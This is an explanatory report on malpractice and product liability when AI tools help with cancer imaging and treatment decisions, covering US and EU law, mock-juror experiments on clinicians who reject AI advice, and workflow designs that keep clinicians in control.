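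The table also depends on what counts as standard care, which can change. Price and colleagues think AI may eventually become part of the standard of care, MedTech Dive reports. According to HealthExec, they expected the change to help physicians first. A physician who departed from usual care on an AI's advice could probably use that advice as a defence well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting AI.

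Physicians might eventually face liability for not using AI. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, told MDedge that if AI became standard for finding blood clots in the lungs, a radiologist who missed a clot without using it could face a claim, though he said medicine had not reached that stage. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

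A standard could require clinicians to use AI without requiring them to agree with it. A radiologist could meet it by looking at every mark and dismissing those she judged wrong, as Mrs Marsh's radiologist did with the blood vessel. If courts treated a duty to use AI as a duty to agree with it, the confirmatory use that was safest in 2019 would become close to obedience. Mock juries already sided with patients more often when a radiologist had rejected a correct AI warning.

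### Claims against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. Medical Economics lists validating software, training staff and auditing results among a hospital's duties. Mello and Guha cite *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients claimed the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

These duties matter most for errors that one clinician cannot see. Mrs Okafor's oncologist saw only a few of the hospital's patients, but the hospital could have compared the program's likelihoods with its own patients' outcomes. After a few hundred cases, a gap between 15% and 40% would have been obvious. The hospital would be in an even weaker position if it had turned the score into a cut-off that the maker never intended. Mr Reid's lawyer could ask whether the department had tested the software on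 local scans and how much time it allowed for each approval.

Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge a tool's legal risk by four things: how likely errors are, how likely somebody is to catch them, how much harm they would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor makes sense for a hospital's lawyers but is a poor guide to patient safety. Mrs Okafor's program would count as low risk on that factor because the patients it harms cannot prove causation.

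Contracts also affect who pays. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to seek contracts under which developers pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals pay for errors from poor deployment or misuse. In 2024 they thought hospitals could get these terms because many developers were competing for customers. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who studies malpractice, told AJMC in 2026 that he suspected software companies would have more bargaining power and be better able to protect themselves from liability.

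### Claims against the maker in the United States

When a product injures somebody, the maker can be liable for a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Mello and Guha explain that American courts have been reluctant to apply these rules to software because it is not a tangible object. In most states, a patient must also show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed. Mr Reid would have to explain how the developers should have built a neural network with over a million settings so that its outline included his spur. Courts have often required patients to identify the flaw that produced an error, so pointing to the missing spur would not be enough.

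Some claims against software makers have survived in court, including one in *Lowe v. Cerner* that a confusing interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A jury can understand that kind of design flaw much more easily than a poorly calibrated probability.

The learned intermediary doctrine is another obstacle to a claim that the maker gave too little warning. Under this rule, which most states apply to prescription drugs and many to medical devices, the maker must warn the physician, not the patient. If the maker told oncologists that its program does not reliably distinguish tumour from collapsed lung, it has probably met its duty, even though Mr Reid never heard about the problem. The rule assumes that the physician will read the warning and apply it to the individual patient. It does not protect a maker that knew its likelihoods were too low for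 some patients and told nobody.

FDA review can protect makers too, depending on the kind of review. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including many injury claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court applied this doctrine to devices with full premarket approval, for which the FDA has examined evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only around 1% of devices have this approval, according to Mondaq's *We Applaud The Preemption Analysis And Outcome In Mack v. CooperSurgical, Inc* (2024), which takes the manufacturers' side. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a 510(k) clearance, which rests on a device's similarity to an older one, generally does not block injury claims. Most imaging AI has only this clearance, so its makers usually cannot rely on preemption.

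Full approval does not block every claim either. A 2024 ruling in Alabama, welcomed in Mondaq's article, held that federal law barred a woman's claims over an approved birth control clip. But Keller (2026) reports in *Birth Control Clip Maker Must Face Injury Case Trial* that a Connecticut judge found that federal law did not bar six women's claims of inadequate warnings about the same clips.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill with sponsors from both parties, could make it easier to sue software makers (McCarty, 2026, *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*).

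### What courts have decided so far

Mello and Guha searched 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, from 2023, is the closest to Mrs Okafor's situation. A heart screening program classified a young adult as "normal" although he had a family history of congenital heart defects. His physicians followed the result, and he died weeks later.

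The court allowed the claim against the physicians to go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement gave physicians the final decision. The developer also did not count as a healthcare provider under state law. A contract term the patient never saw therefore helped move responsibility from the company to the physicians, without making them more likely to catch the error.

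One state's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and other courts have allowed negligence claims against software developers. Mello and Guha also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software. A court could therefore decide a case about a neural network by following a ruling about a program with fixed rules, even though an expert can read only the fixed rules line by line. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

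Experts cited in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) say radiology still has few legal precedents. The best-documented recent suits concern surgery. Acclarent's TruDi system uses scans and instrument tracking to show surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, and the company added AI to it in 2021. Two women who had strokes after sinus operations have sued Acclarent in Texas. According to Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, one of them alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits.

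Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted eight unconfirmed reports to the FDA of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change, and at least 100 afterwards. These reports do not establish what caused the problems, and surgeons may have used the system more often in the later period. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

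The Texas dispute has so far been partly about documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports that on 21 September 2026 an appeals court refused Acclarent's petition over redacted passages in its records. The ruling does not show that the system was at fault. It matters because patients can seldom identify a design flaw without the company's own tests, and courts in many European countries have had less power to order companies to hand over such tests.

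### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes several of these obstacles for patients. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Liability is strict, so a patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

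A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No outlining program is perfect, so one missed spur of tumour may not prove a defect. The maker would point to its instruction that a clinician must review every outline. But courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a maker can foresee that busy clinicians will sometimes approve a plausible outline too readily. Experiments such as the German one on bladder outlines make it harder for makers to deny that this is foreseeable.

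A recall also counts in judging whether a product is defective. Reuters reports that researchers linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which were issued within a year of authorisation.

If a patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could transform Mrs Okafor's case, because the maker's test results might show that its 15% really meant 40%. The directive also requires courts to presume certain facts unless the maker disproves them:

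- **Defect:** the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- **Causation:** the patient has established a defect, and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- **Either or both:** technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

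Once the AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to medical devices, a court might presume that a product was defective if its maker ignored them. Mrs Okafor's claim may still fail despite the presumptions, because the maker could argue that 60% of patients like her would not have responded to the drug. National courts would have to decide whether that disproves causation.

The directive treats human review very differently from the American court in *Sampson*. A maker's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective program left out Mr Reid's spur and his oncologist carelessly approved the outline, Mr Reid could recover full compensation from the maker. The maker could then seek a contribution from the hospital where national law allowed it. It also cannot limit its liability to him by contract.

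Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For software, that time extends for as long as the maker controls the product. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that control lasts as long as the maker can supply updates. A company whose program became miscalibrated as treatments changed could therefore not escape liability merely because the program was sound when sold.

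A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a program for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. Building a new 25% cut-off into the software might be a substantial modification, but telling doctors to apply the same cut-off probably would not be, because the software itself would be unchanged.

### Which patients can use the new rules

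Each country has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. That count seems to leave out Germany's new act, published on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, though the government said it would meet the deadline. In a country that has not written the directive into its law, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

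National versions also differ. German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty. This makes the presumptions easier to use.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, and the two systems are expected to run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* states that a substantial update could bring an older program under the new rules. Two patients harmed by the same brand of software in the same week could therefore have different rights, depending on when their hospitals'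 versions reached the market.

The directive does not cover claims that a doctor or hospital was careless, which national law still governs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). A European patient may now find it easier to sue the maker than the oncologist, the reverse of the usual American position.

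The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European rules. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland must adopt the new EU rules under its special trading arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September.

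### Blame for errors that nobody could see

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers. In cancer care, the objection is that an oncologist's signature may protect the software's maker more than the patient. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim quotes, argue similarly that because people think of operators as in control, responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator".

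Negligence law should not, in principle, punish anyone for an error that no reasonable clinician could have seen, so Mrs Okafor's oncologist has a good defence. But if the maker and hospital also escape liability, Mrs Okafor bears the whole loss. Errors that nobody can see are therefore at least as much a problem for patients as for clinicians.

The objection is stronger for errors that are visible but easy to miss. An expert witness who knows where Mr Reid's cancer came back will find the spur at once, but his oncologist had to find it among many structures, starting from a smooth and plausible outline. Blaming only the clinician leaves out part of the cause if the software makes a careful clinician more likely to miss something, as it did in Taib's experiment, or if her department gave her two minutes for a check that needed ten.

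It seems reasonable to hold clinicians responsible for accepting an output they could have refused, because otherwise their signatures would mean little and they would have less reason to check carefully. But clinicians may be allowed to refuse an output without having the information and time to know when they should. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, took account of this in an October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

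By those criteria, Mr Reid's oncologist should bear much of the responsibility if she had time to check, because she had the scan and could have redrawn the line. The maker should bear more if it knew but did not disclose that its program tended to omit spurs. In Mrs Okafor's case, most of the responsibility belongs to the maker and the hospital, which had the data to test the likelihoods. Her oncologist should be responsible for how she used the number, such as ruling out a drug without discussing it.

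The AMA's policy of 9 November 2026 calls for laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, and for vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. A law that protected reasoned refusals would make it easier for clinicians to use their own judgement. If it covered every refusal, it would also protect a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan.

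## How do jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with the AI?

Courts have decided few malpractice cases about AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Each participant reads a short account of a lawsuit. The researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the AI flagged the scan, so a clear difference between the groups' verdicts should come from that detail.

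### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Researchers at Brown University, led by Michael Bernstein, published the main experiment on missed findings in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and 682 others read about one who missed a lung cancer. Each case had five versions, which differed only in their information about AI. Participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

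| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it calls normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct alert, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when there was no AI. Some of this increase is reasonable. An alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again and suggests that the abnormality was visible, so a miss after an alert can be worse care than a miss without one.

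When the AI had also missed the abnormality, slightly fewer participants sided with the patient than when there was no AI, but in the brain case this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Agreeing with software that was wrong therefore neither clearly protected the radiologist nor harmed the defence. Mr Reid's claim is closest to this version, because the software left the spur out of the outline and his oncologist approved it.

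### What the error rates changed

The two error rates in the experiment could describe one reasonably good program. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans. It flags 100, and 50 of those show a bleed. It calls the other 900 normal, but 9 of those show a bleed. A radiologist who uses this program well has to reject half of its alerts. Nobody sues over those correct rejections, so jurors hear only about a rejected alert that turned out to be right.

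Telling participants the AI's false alarm rate lowered the share siding with the patient in the brain case from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not clearly different from the share without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". In the cancer case, the error rates lowered the shares by only 6 or 7 points, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance in groups of about 136 people. The researchers suggest that participants may have responded to the severity of the outcome or the kind of disease.

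Error rates can also mislead a jury. If half of a program's alerts are false, an alert still means a 50% chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to look very carefully. The 1% figure is even less informative alone, because it depends on how common bleeds are. In a hospital where 1% of scans show a bleed, a program that labelled every scan normal would also be wrong only 1% of the time. Participants who read the 1% figure judged the radiologist much less harshly, although that figure alone could not show whether the AI was good at finding bleeds.

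### A reading before the alert

The Brown researchers, with colleagues from Penn State and Seton Hall University, then tested whether how the radiologist worked affected the verdict. Nature Health published the results in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the invented case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a CT scan to check for bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. Doctors give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

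In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the alert. Of the 142 participants who read this version, 106 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the alert and reached the same conclusion each time. Of the 140 participants who read that version, 74 (about 53%) found against the radiologist. Chance would very rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0002).

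In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey notes that 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments had different participants. Carey also suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the case, because the radiologist overruled the AI. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care, or that the first reading proved the opinion was the radiologist's own.

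The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the second version both added a reading and put one before the alert. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that it is also unknown whether an earlier reading would help a radiologist's defence if the AI had missed the bleed. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the experiment measured blame but not safety. In the Milan mammogram experiment, forming a view first did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice.

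### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

The experiments closest to a treatment decision concern the dose of a chemotherapy drug. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study that recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the 1,356 who passed the study's checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose, 4,500 mg. Her physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests less risk of liability.

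In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the care was good enough.

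| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

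(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a scale that ends at 7.)

In 2020, the AI's support raised participants' ratings of the physician more than giving standard care did. Ratings were 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose given, whichever dose it was, and 0.68 points higher when the dose was standard, whether or not the physician had followed the AI. Participants rated the standard dose 5.77 when the AI had recommended it but 4.55 when the physician gave it against the AI's advice, although Price and colleagues had expected standard care to protect a physician whatever the AI advised. Even so, only the nonstandard dose given against the AI's advice averaged below the middle of the scale.

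Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same as in 2020. But the effect of the AI's support was only 0.42 points, about a third as large. Public attitudes may have changed, or the new wording, which asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, may have mattered. The average effect was about 0.2 points among German adults and about 0.5 among German physicians, who were also more lenient overall. These physicians all worked at four academic hospitals and may judge colleagues differently from court-appointed experts.

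Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care, and more freedom when it does not. Neither experiment included a patient who expressed a preference or tested a likelihood such as Mrs Marsh's 30%. Jurors might well accept a patient's preference, such as hers for radiotherapy, as a reason to depart from a program's advice.

### The incentive to defer

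These experiments suggest that a clinician who wants to avoid blame should usually agree with the AI. If she rejects a correct alert, jurors are more likely to find against her. If she accepts a false alarm, the usual result is an unnecessary test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that when clinicians agree with the AI to avoid blame, patients face anxiety, discomfort and extra tests.

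The penalty could lead a radiologist to order more scans. Suppose she considers only her own trouble and legal risk, and without AI she orders a follow-up scan when she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 4%. In the brain case, rejecting an alert made a verdict against the radiologist about 1.3 times as likely (72.9 ÷ 56.3). If patients are equally likely to sue either way, her cut-off after an alert falls to about 3% (4 ÷ 1.3). She would then also scan patients whose chance of a bleed, after she has taken the alert into account, is between 3% and 4%, and at least 96 in 100 of them would have no bleed.

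Real radiologists also care about their patients, and any single scan is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 examinations, or about every seven years. At that rate, most radiologists can expect a claim during their careers.

More deference could help patients where the AI is better than the clinician, as it was for most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues. But the legal incentive to defer depends only loosely on the AI's accuracy. Unless jurors learn how often a program is wrong, they may punish a radiologist as severely for rejecting an alert from a poor program as for rejecting one from a good program.

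Hospitals also have reason to worry about blame. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, participants held the hospital more responsible for harm, and said they would be more likely to complain or sue, when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. These reactions were weaker if the physician had worked interactively with the AI. A hospital could therefore benefit from keeping a clinician visibly involved even if her review caught few errors.

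The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Participants read short written accounts and gave their verdicts alone, whereas a real jury would hear opposing experts, probably look at the scan, and deliberate, any of which could shrink or enlarge the penalty. Most claims settle before trial, though Tobia and colleagues note that the likely verdict still affects the settlement. The participants in the experiments on missed findings were all American. If an oncologist mistook a real spur of tumour for collapsed lung and cut it from the software's outline, jurors might judge her as harshly as the radiologist who dismissed a correct alert, but this is a guess because nobody has run a comparable experiment on outlines.

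### Whether clinicians already defer

Nobody appears to have measured whether fear of a lawsuit changes how clinicians respond to AI in routine care. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) came closest. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four separate sessions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, they saw results that they believed came from AI. The researchers told them that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file for one of these three sessions, and that the results would not be saved for another.

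Eight of the X-rays showed no cancer but came with a false "abnormal" result. The radiologists asked for an unnecessary CT scan in 51.4% of these readings without AI, 80.5% when they thought the result would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought it would stay on file. The increase from 80.5% to 86.0% was statistically significant (p = 0.03) and is what we would expect if radiologists feared having a disagreement on record. But the researchers analysed only five radiologists, because the sixth had seen through the cover story. Each read the eight X-rays once per session, making 40 readings, so the increase is about two readings. When the AI wrongly reported "normal", missed cancers also rose from 26.7% to 33.0% if the result would stay on file, but this could be chance.

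The much larger rise, from 51.4% to 80.5%, happened when the radiologists expected no record of the AI's result. In this experiment, the wrong advice seems to have mattered far more than the record. The radiologists knew that no patient could sue them, so a record might have a stronger effect in a hospital.

A newer experiment varied what physicians read about their responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, analysed 96 licensed physicians recruited through a Chinese online platform. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change the diagnosis. Physicians told they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, and those who read no statement about responsibility were right in 59.2%. Physicians told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers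 agreed with the AI more often than either group and were right in only 49.6% of cases, though their lower accuracy could be due to chance.

Being told they were fully responsible therefore did not push these physicians towards the AI. This is only weak evidence against the incentive to defer, because a general statement about responsibility differs from a specific penalty for disagreeing. Hospital records have not settled the matter either, because the American lung clot study could not distinguish fear of liability from growing trust.

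Clinicians' beliefs about the law may matter more than how jurors would actually vote. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*. The physicians worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital, and they were unsure how their usual ways of reducing legal risk, such as careful notes, would have to change. Mansi and Riedl also cite earlier research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk and didn't update their estimates when the law changed. If the same is true for AI, the legal protection that the American Medical Association wants for physicians who reject AI advice could become law without making many of them more willing to reject it.

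## How can the work be arranged so that the clinician makes the decision?

A hospital controls what clinicians see on the screen, when they see it and how long they have to check it. Designers of clinical decision support worked on these choices long before neural networks. Their usual rule of thumb, the "five rights", is to give the right information to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel and at the right point in the work. Mrs Marsh's 30% would be no use to her radiologist, who does not choose the treatment, or to an oncologist who received it the day after she signed the consent form.

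Hospital computers have warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors override these warnings about half the time. A doctor may have good reason to do so, such as information about the patient that the computer lacks. But a doctor who has dismissed a hundred irrelevant warnings will expect the next one to be irrelevant too, and nothing on the screen distinguishes a warning that matters. A doctor can check a drug warning against her own knowledge of the two drugs, but an AI result is harder to check because she usually can't see how the neural network reached it.

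### Reading before or after the AI

Kocak and Cuocolo advise departments to decide when readers first see the AI's output and to apply the same rule to everyone. One advantage of an unaided first reading is that it leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgement. If she records 46 millimetres before the software shows 52, anyone can later see that she formed her own view. This is unclear when she sees the software's figure first and reports the same one, because she may have copied it.

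The benefit to patients is less certain, since the radiologists in the Milan experiment gave up correct answers about as often when the advice came second. A first reading also takes time. Before opening the software's draft, an oncologist could mark just the top and bottom of the tumour and any doubtful stretch of edge, rather than draw every outline by hand. This might draw her attention to a spur, but the shortcut would need testing. A likelihood is easier to hold back than an outline. A tumour board can write down the treatment it favours before looking at the 30%, much as the doctors did in the Australian prostate study and the American study of radiation doses.

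Triage software works against this arrangement, because a reader who finds a scan at the top of the list already knows that the software suspects something. Kocak and Cuocolo recommend that trainees spend periods reading without AI so that they learn to search a scan themselves.

*Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who co-founded a company that develops radiology AI, thinks AI should handle some categories of case alone and radiologists should handle the others without AI. His reason is that radiologists who read with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its good findings. This arrangement would protect radiologists' judgement in the cases they keep, but no clinician would decide the cases given to AI.

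### Probabilities, categories and recommendations

The clinician and the patient can set the decision threshold themselves if the software gives a probability rather than a recommendation or a label such as "high benefit", either of which has a threshold built in.

Probabilities are harder to use. Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, interviewed seven cancer-imaging physicians at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. One said that measurements from scans can be difficult to interpret, so he relies on published cut-offs, though he knew that researchers often set these in very specific situations that don't match all his patients. A screen could show the probability first, with any cut-off beside it and a note of who set the cut-off and for which patients.

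Showing uncertainty would help a reviewer decide where to look. Outlining software could shade the parts of an outline where the network's probability is close to 50%, which in Mrs Marsh's scan might well have included the collapsed lung. Kocak and Cuocolo favour calibrated confidence estimates for this reason. But reviewers may look less carefully at unshaded areas, even though a network can be confident and wrong. They may also handle uncertain numbers badly. In the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, intermediate probabilities made radiologists less accurate.

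Error rates need to describe patients like the one being treated. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI for a large American practice, explains to Orenstein that a positive result is more trustworthy where the disease is common, and a negative one where it is rare. Suppose a program flags 90% of people with cancer and clears 90% of people without it. In two groups of 1,000 patients, its results would mean different things:

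| | Screening, 1% have cancer | Specialist clinic, 30% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have cancer | 9 of 108 (8%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Cleared patients who do not | 891 of 892 (99.9%) | 630 of 660 (95%) |

"90% accurate" is true in both places, but the clinician can't work out either figure from it. The rates can also differ between groups of patients in the same clinic. Kocak and Cuocolo cite a large study in which AI models for chest X-rays missed disease more often in women and Black patients. A hospital needs enough patients in each group to print a reliable rate for that group, and small hospitals may not have them.

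The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Kocak and Cuocolo describe a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not restore it.

### Time, edits and reasons

Clinicians may spend less time on scans where the software finds nothing, even though it may have missed something in them. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, readers with AI spent 10.8 seconds on X-rays in which it had found nothing, compared with 13.1 seconds without AI. Where it had found something, the time hardly changed. The faster readings may have been just as good, but a hospital won't find out if it measures only the time saved.

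A department has to subtract checking time from the time it expects to save. If a radiotherapy plan has 20 structures and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking takes 10 minutes, so software that saves 20 minutes of drawing saves 10 overall. A clinician can wait out a lock on the approval button while answering email, although locking it for a few minutes would be easier than protecting time for checks in the schedule.

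Requiring clinicians to edit every outline is a poor safeguard, because those who agree with an outline would have to change it for no reason. Requiring them to give a reason is more promising, but many systems would naturally ask for one only when the clinician disagrees. That makes agreeing quicker and adds to the legal incentive to defer. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason either way, such as "edge follows the vessel on all slices" or "includes collapsed lung". The hospital should ask for reasons only where an error could change the treatment, so that clinicians don't start entering them without thinking.

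### Recording disagreement

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is piloting a scheme in which AI helps to decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% were approved after clinicians had reviewed them. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that it had not, or 58%. These decisions were about payment, not care, but the record of disagreement shows that review often changed the answer.

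Kottler uses agreement rates to find radiologists who may have stopped checking. She told Knowable Magazine that if a program is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99% of its results, someone should talk to that radiologist. Out of 1,000 results, 50 would be wrong and the radiologist would have rejected only 10, so the radiologist would have accepted at least 40 errors. An agreement rate of 95% wouldn't prove that the radiologist had caught the errors, because the 50 rejected results could all have been correct.

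Recording a clinician's disagreement with the software has legal as well as clinical drawbacks, because a patient's lawyer could use the record if the clinician turned out to be wrong. A hospital can't leave something that affected a patient's care out of her notes, but it can analyse patterns of disagreement separately and without names, and tell staff in advance how it will use them.

### When to ask a second clinician

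A second clinician helps most when she does not start from the same draft. In the German bladder study, combining 13 physicians' corrections still left most of the original error. A colleague who drew only the doubtful part of Mrs Marsh's tumour outline, without seeing the software's line or the oncologist's, would give a more independent opinion in a few minutes. Departments don't have time to do this for every structure, so they could keep it for edges where a mistake would leave cancer untreated or damage a vital organ.

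The tumour board already provides other opinions on the choice of treatment. A radiation oncologist in the Lausanne interviews said that, left alone, surgeons would always want to operate and radiation oncologists to irradiate. But another physician said that a meeting typically covers 10 to 20 patients. If a meeting lasts two hours, 20 patients get six minutes each. The board can't be expected to discover in that time that a likelihood came from a faulty outline, so somebody has to check for this before the meeting.

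### What doctors need in order to challenge an output

Contestability is the ability to challenge an output and have the challenge affect what happens next. Verma and colleagues found that the physicians they studied had a favourable attitude to AI, but that their trust in it depended more on whether they had tested it against their own judgement. A radiology professor said she did not believe in any tool she had not tried on her own patients. She had worked on a breast imaging technique that performed well in Europe but failed when she tried it in Asia, where patients' breasts differed.

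The physicians also described obstacles to such testing. Programs changed so quickly that a careful validation could be out of date by the time it finished. Neural networks used some image features that a radiation oncologist could not connect to the tumour or explain to a patient. The radiology professor said it was not easy to believe the AI when it contradicted a physician's own assessment. Verma and colleagues call for more research on how tumour boards settle disagreements, since a program's recommendation may conflict with the members' views.

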